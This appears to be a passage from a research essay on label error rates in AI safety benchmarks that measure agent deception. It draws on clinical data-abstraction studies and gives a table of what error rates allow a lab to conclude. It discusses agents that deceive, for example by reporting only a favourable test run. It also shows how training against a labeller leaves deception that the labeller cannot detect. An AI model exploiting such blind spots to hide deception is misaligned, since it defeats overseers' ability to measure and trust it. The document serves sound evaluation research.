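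Other studies compared a model with data that people had abstracted, which also contained errors. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 22 open models differed from hospital staff on 5.2% of values from stroke reports. When physicians and medical students reviewed samples of the differences, the model did better than the staff on seven of the eight variables, so its error rate was probably lower than 5.2%. A smaller study, *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (Schwartz, 2026), found that an AI assistant differed from the agreed human answer on nine of 130 scores for pain and improvement, and that all nine differences were minor.

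These studies also suggest that the older human error rates borrowed here, 3.0% and 6.6%, are still reasonable. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) reports that about 7.5% of the routine data at a radiation oncology department did not match the values found on review. The research assistant who read ultrasound reports for Li and colleagues got 1.6% wrong. Both older rates fall between these two.

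In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians extracted data from some records by hand and corrected a model's output on others. They were 68% accurate by hand and 89% accurate with the model. The model alone scored 69% on a similar list of variables, so the clinicians appear to have removed about two-thirds of its errors, close to the assumed catch rate. However, the reference answers came from a single clinician, and independent raters agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

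For a pipeline in which AI extracts both simple and difficult facts, 9% is a better starting estimate of the error rate than 3.0% or 6.6%. That estimate may be too high for the strongest current models, which are more capable than those in these studies.

### What the laboratory could conclude

Suppose the laboratory has labels for 1,000 transcripts and wants to know whether its agents ever deceive. If they never do, every wrong label is a false "yes", and the reported deception rate will equal the error rate, apart from chance variation.

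The table shows the lowest reported rate that label errors and chance (at the 95% level) could not explain. For two systems with 1,000 transcripts each, the last column shows the largest gap that label errors alone could produce. This gap is twice the average error rate, and it would occur if every error made one system look worse or the other look better.

| Labels still wrong | False "yes" labels if no agent deceives | Reported rate that rules out zero | Largest gap from errors alone |
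|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9 | 1.5% | 1.8 points |
| 2.0% | 20 | 2.9% | 4.0 points |
| 3.8% | 38 | 5.0% | 7.6 points |
| 6.1% | 61 | 7.6% | 12.2 points |
| 9.0% | 90 | 10.8% | 18.0 points |

If the true deception rate is 1%, and labeling errors are equally likely on honest and deceptive transcripts, the laboratory could usually rule out a deception rate of zero with 0.9% of its labels wrong. With 2.0% wrong, its chances of doing so would be little better than even, and with 6.1% wrong, it would usually fail.

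A laboratory relying on borrowed error rates has a harder problem because it does not know which row applies. If the error rate could be anything from 0.9% to 6.1%, only a reported rate above 7.6% would rule out a true rate of zero. A true rate of 10% would normally produce a reported rate above that threshold. If the true rate were 5% and the labels were good, the laboratory would report about 5.8%. It could not rule out zero, because it could not show that the labels were good.

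When two systems are compared, the last column shows the worst case, and chance could add as much as about four points. A reported gap of 20 points would therefore be reliable even if 6.1% of the labels were wrong. A gap of two points would not be reliable even at 0.9%, unless the laboratory had shown that errors were about equally common for both systems and in both directions. It would then have to allow only for chance. If the two systems' true rates were 2% and 4%, the measured gap would, on average, just exceed the chance margin with 0.9% of labels wrong, but not with 6.1%.

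### Why the clinical rates might apply

People who read medical records or agent transcripts have to apply a written definition to a long document, and they may also have to find the one entry that counts among several that look relevant. The physicians in the lymphoma study often rejected a date because it belonged to a different event. A labeller can similarly pick the wrong test run when an agent runs its tests three times and reports only the last result.

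The errors are also hard to detect automatically. Garza and colleagues point out that range checks miss values that are wrong but plausible. Someone has to check those values against the record. The problem is worse for deception labels, because "yes" and "no" are both always plausible.

Some measurements from safety research are consistent with error rates between the two clinical starting rates. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests whether models deceive during software work, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses. They agreed on 92% of responses in one type of scenario and 90% in the other. If they were equally accurate and made errors independently, each was wrong about 4% to 5% of the time. If they shared some errors, the rate would be higher.

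### Why they might not apply

The most serious objection to applying clinical error rates to safety benchmarks is that safety labels often depend on judgement, whereas a clinical data field usually has a correct value on record. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which compares models' confidence with their deception, acknowledges that no true deception label exists for the responses it studied.

Agreement can be much lower than in SWE-DeceptionBench. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers read conversations between AI agents and answered yes/no questions about how one agent had influenced another. Pairs of workers agreed on 68% of the answers. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27. By the same calculation as before, each worker would be wrong 20% of the time, but it makes little sense to call these errors if the question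 has no settled answer.

Training and clear definitions seem to help. *DECOR* (2026) had two specialists in AI deception label 600 scenarios. They agreed almost perfectly in most subject areas, but their kappa for responses about education was 0.55. In *Four Bridges* (2026), which studies deception in a game, three annotators reached an agreement score of 0.71, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. One of the two rules that caused most of the disagreement concerned whether a deceptive act still counts if the agent later reveals more. A similar question arises with the agents in the laboratory's transcripts that correct themselves.

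The benchmarks' labels show the same difficulty. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures on 24 benchmarks and classified 289 disputed items. The detector was wrong in 79 and the label was clearly wrong in 89. The other 121 depended on how to interpret the response or how broadly to define the behaviour.

But some clinical data also requires judgement. The raters in the bowel disease study agreed only 70% of the time, and the cardiac registry included questions about frailty. The clinical figures are a reasonable guide for factual labels, such as whether an agent's log showed a failed test. The laboratory should expect more disputes over labels that depend on judgement, and should measure those disputes itself.

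Clinical error rates may carry over to safety benchmarks even though the reassuring trial results do not. Randomised trials compare groups, and similar errors in both groups partly offset each other. If 6.1% of yes/no labels are wrong in each group and the true rates are 30% and 20%, the reported rates would be 32.4% and 23.7%, so the difference would shrink only from 10 percentage points to 8.8. Safety tests often report a single rate instead, and the same errors would turn a true rate of 1% into 7.0%.

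Some of this evidence is also old. The pooled studies date from 1978 to 2008 and measured people's errors, and MedCalc-Bench tested much weaker models than today's. The 2026 studies partly make up for this, but they also show that errors on difficult questions are still not rare with better models.

One direct measurement is much lower than the clinical rates. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, which its builders generated automatically and filtered. Five graduate students who study agent safety then audited all the records and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels, or 0.5%. Even if they caught only 30% of the wrong labels, about 12 would remain. They also corrected at least one finer label, such as the source of the risk, in 129 records.

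The rate may be low because generated and filtered scenarios are probably clearer than transcripts from real use. Still, it shows that clinical error rates can greatly overestimate the errors in some safety datasets, though they can underestimate them in others.

Finally, AI developers may train systems against the labels, which has no real equivalent in medical record abstraction. Training on faulty labels can lower accuracy, as it did with MedCalc-Bench, and it can also increase the share of cases that a labeller misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and the labeller catches 90. The developer then trains the agent to avoid "yes" labels, which removes nine-tenths of the deception the labeller can catch and none of the rest, leaving nine detectable cases and ten undetectable ones. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate falls from 9% to 0.9%, while the true rate falls only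 from 10% to 1.9%. The labeller now misses more than half of the deception, so an error rate measured before training would be far too low.

### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark can replace the borrowed numbers with its own by publishing a few measurements:

- **The starting rate.** People label a random sample of items from the source before anyone checks the model's labels. Matheson and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by category and by question, since an average can hide the questions on which a model nearly always fails. They also regret not having recorded how often the abstractors agreed within each category.
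- **The catch and overcorrection rates.** Planted errors can supply both, which a count of changed labels like ATBench's cannot.
- **Flag recall.** This requires a check of unflagged items, like the one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.
- **The final error rate.** This takes independent double labelling of a random sample of the finished dataset.

The final error rate matters most to anyone using the scores, because it replaces the whole calculation. With 500 items and an error rate of 3.8%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish that row of the decision table from the rows on either side. The builders can use the other measurements to see where to improve.

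The benchmark should also report the number of labelling errors in each direction. ATBench, for example, reports four changes from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. False "yes" labels matter most in a test of rare behaviour. The benchmark should give a separate count of items on which reviewers could not agree. If developers train on the labels, someone should repeat the final check on transcripts from the newly trained system.
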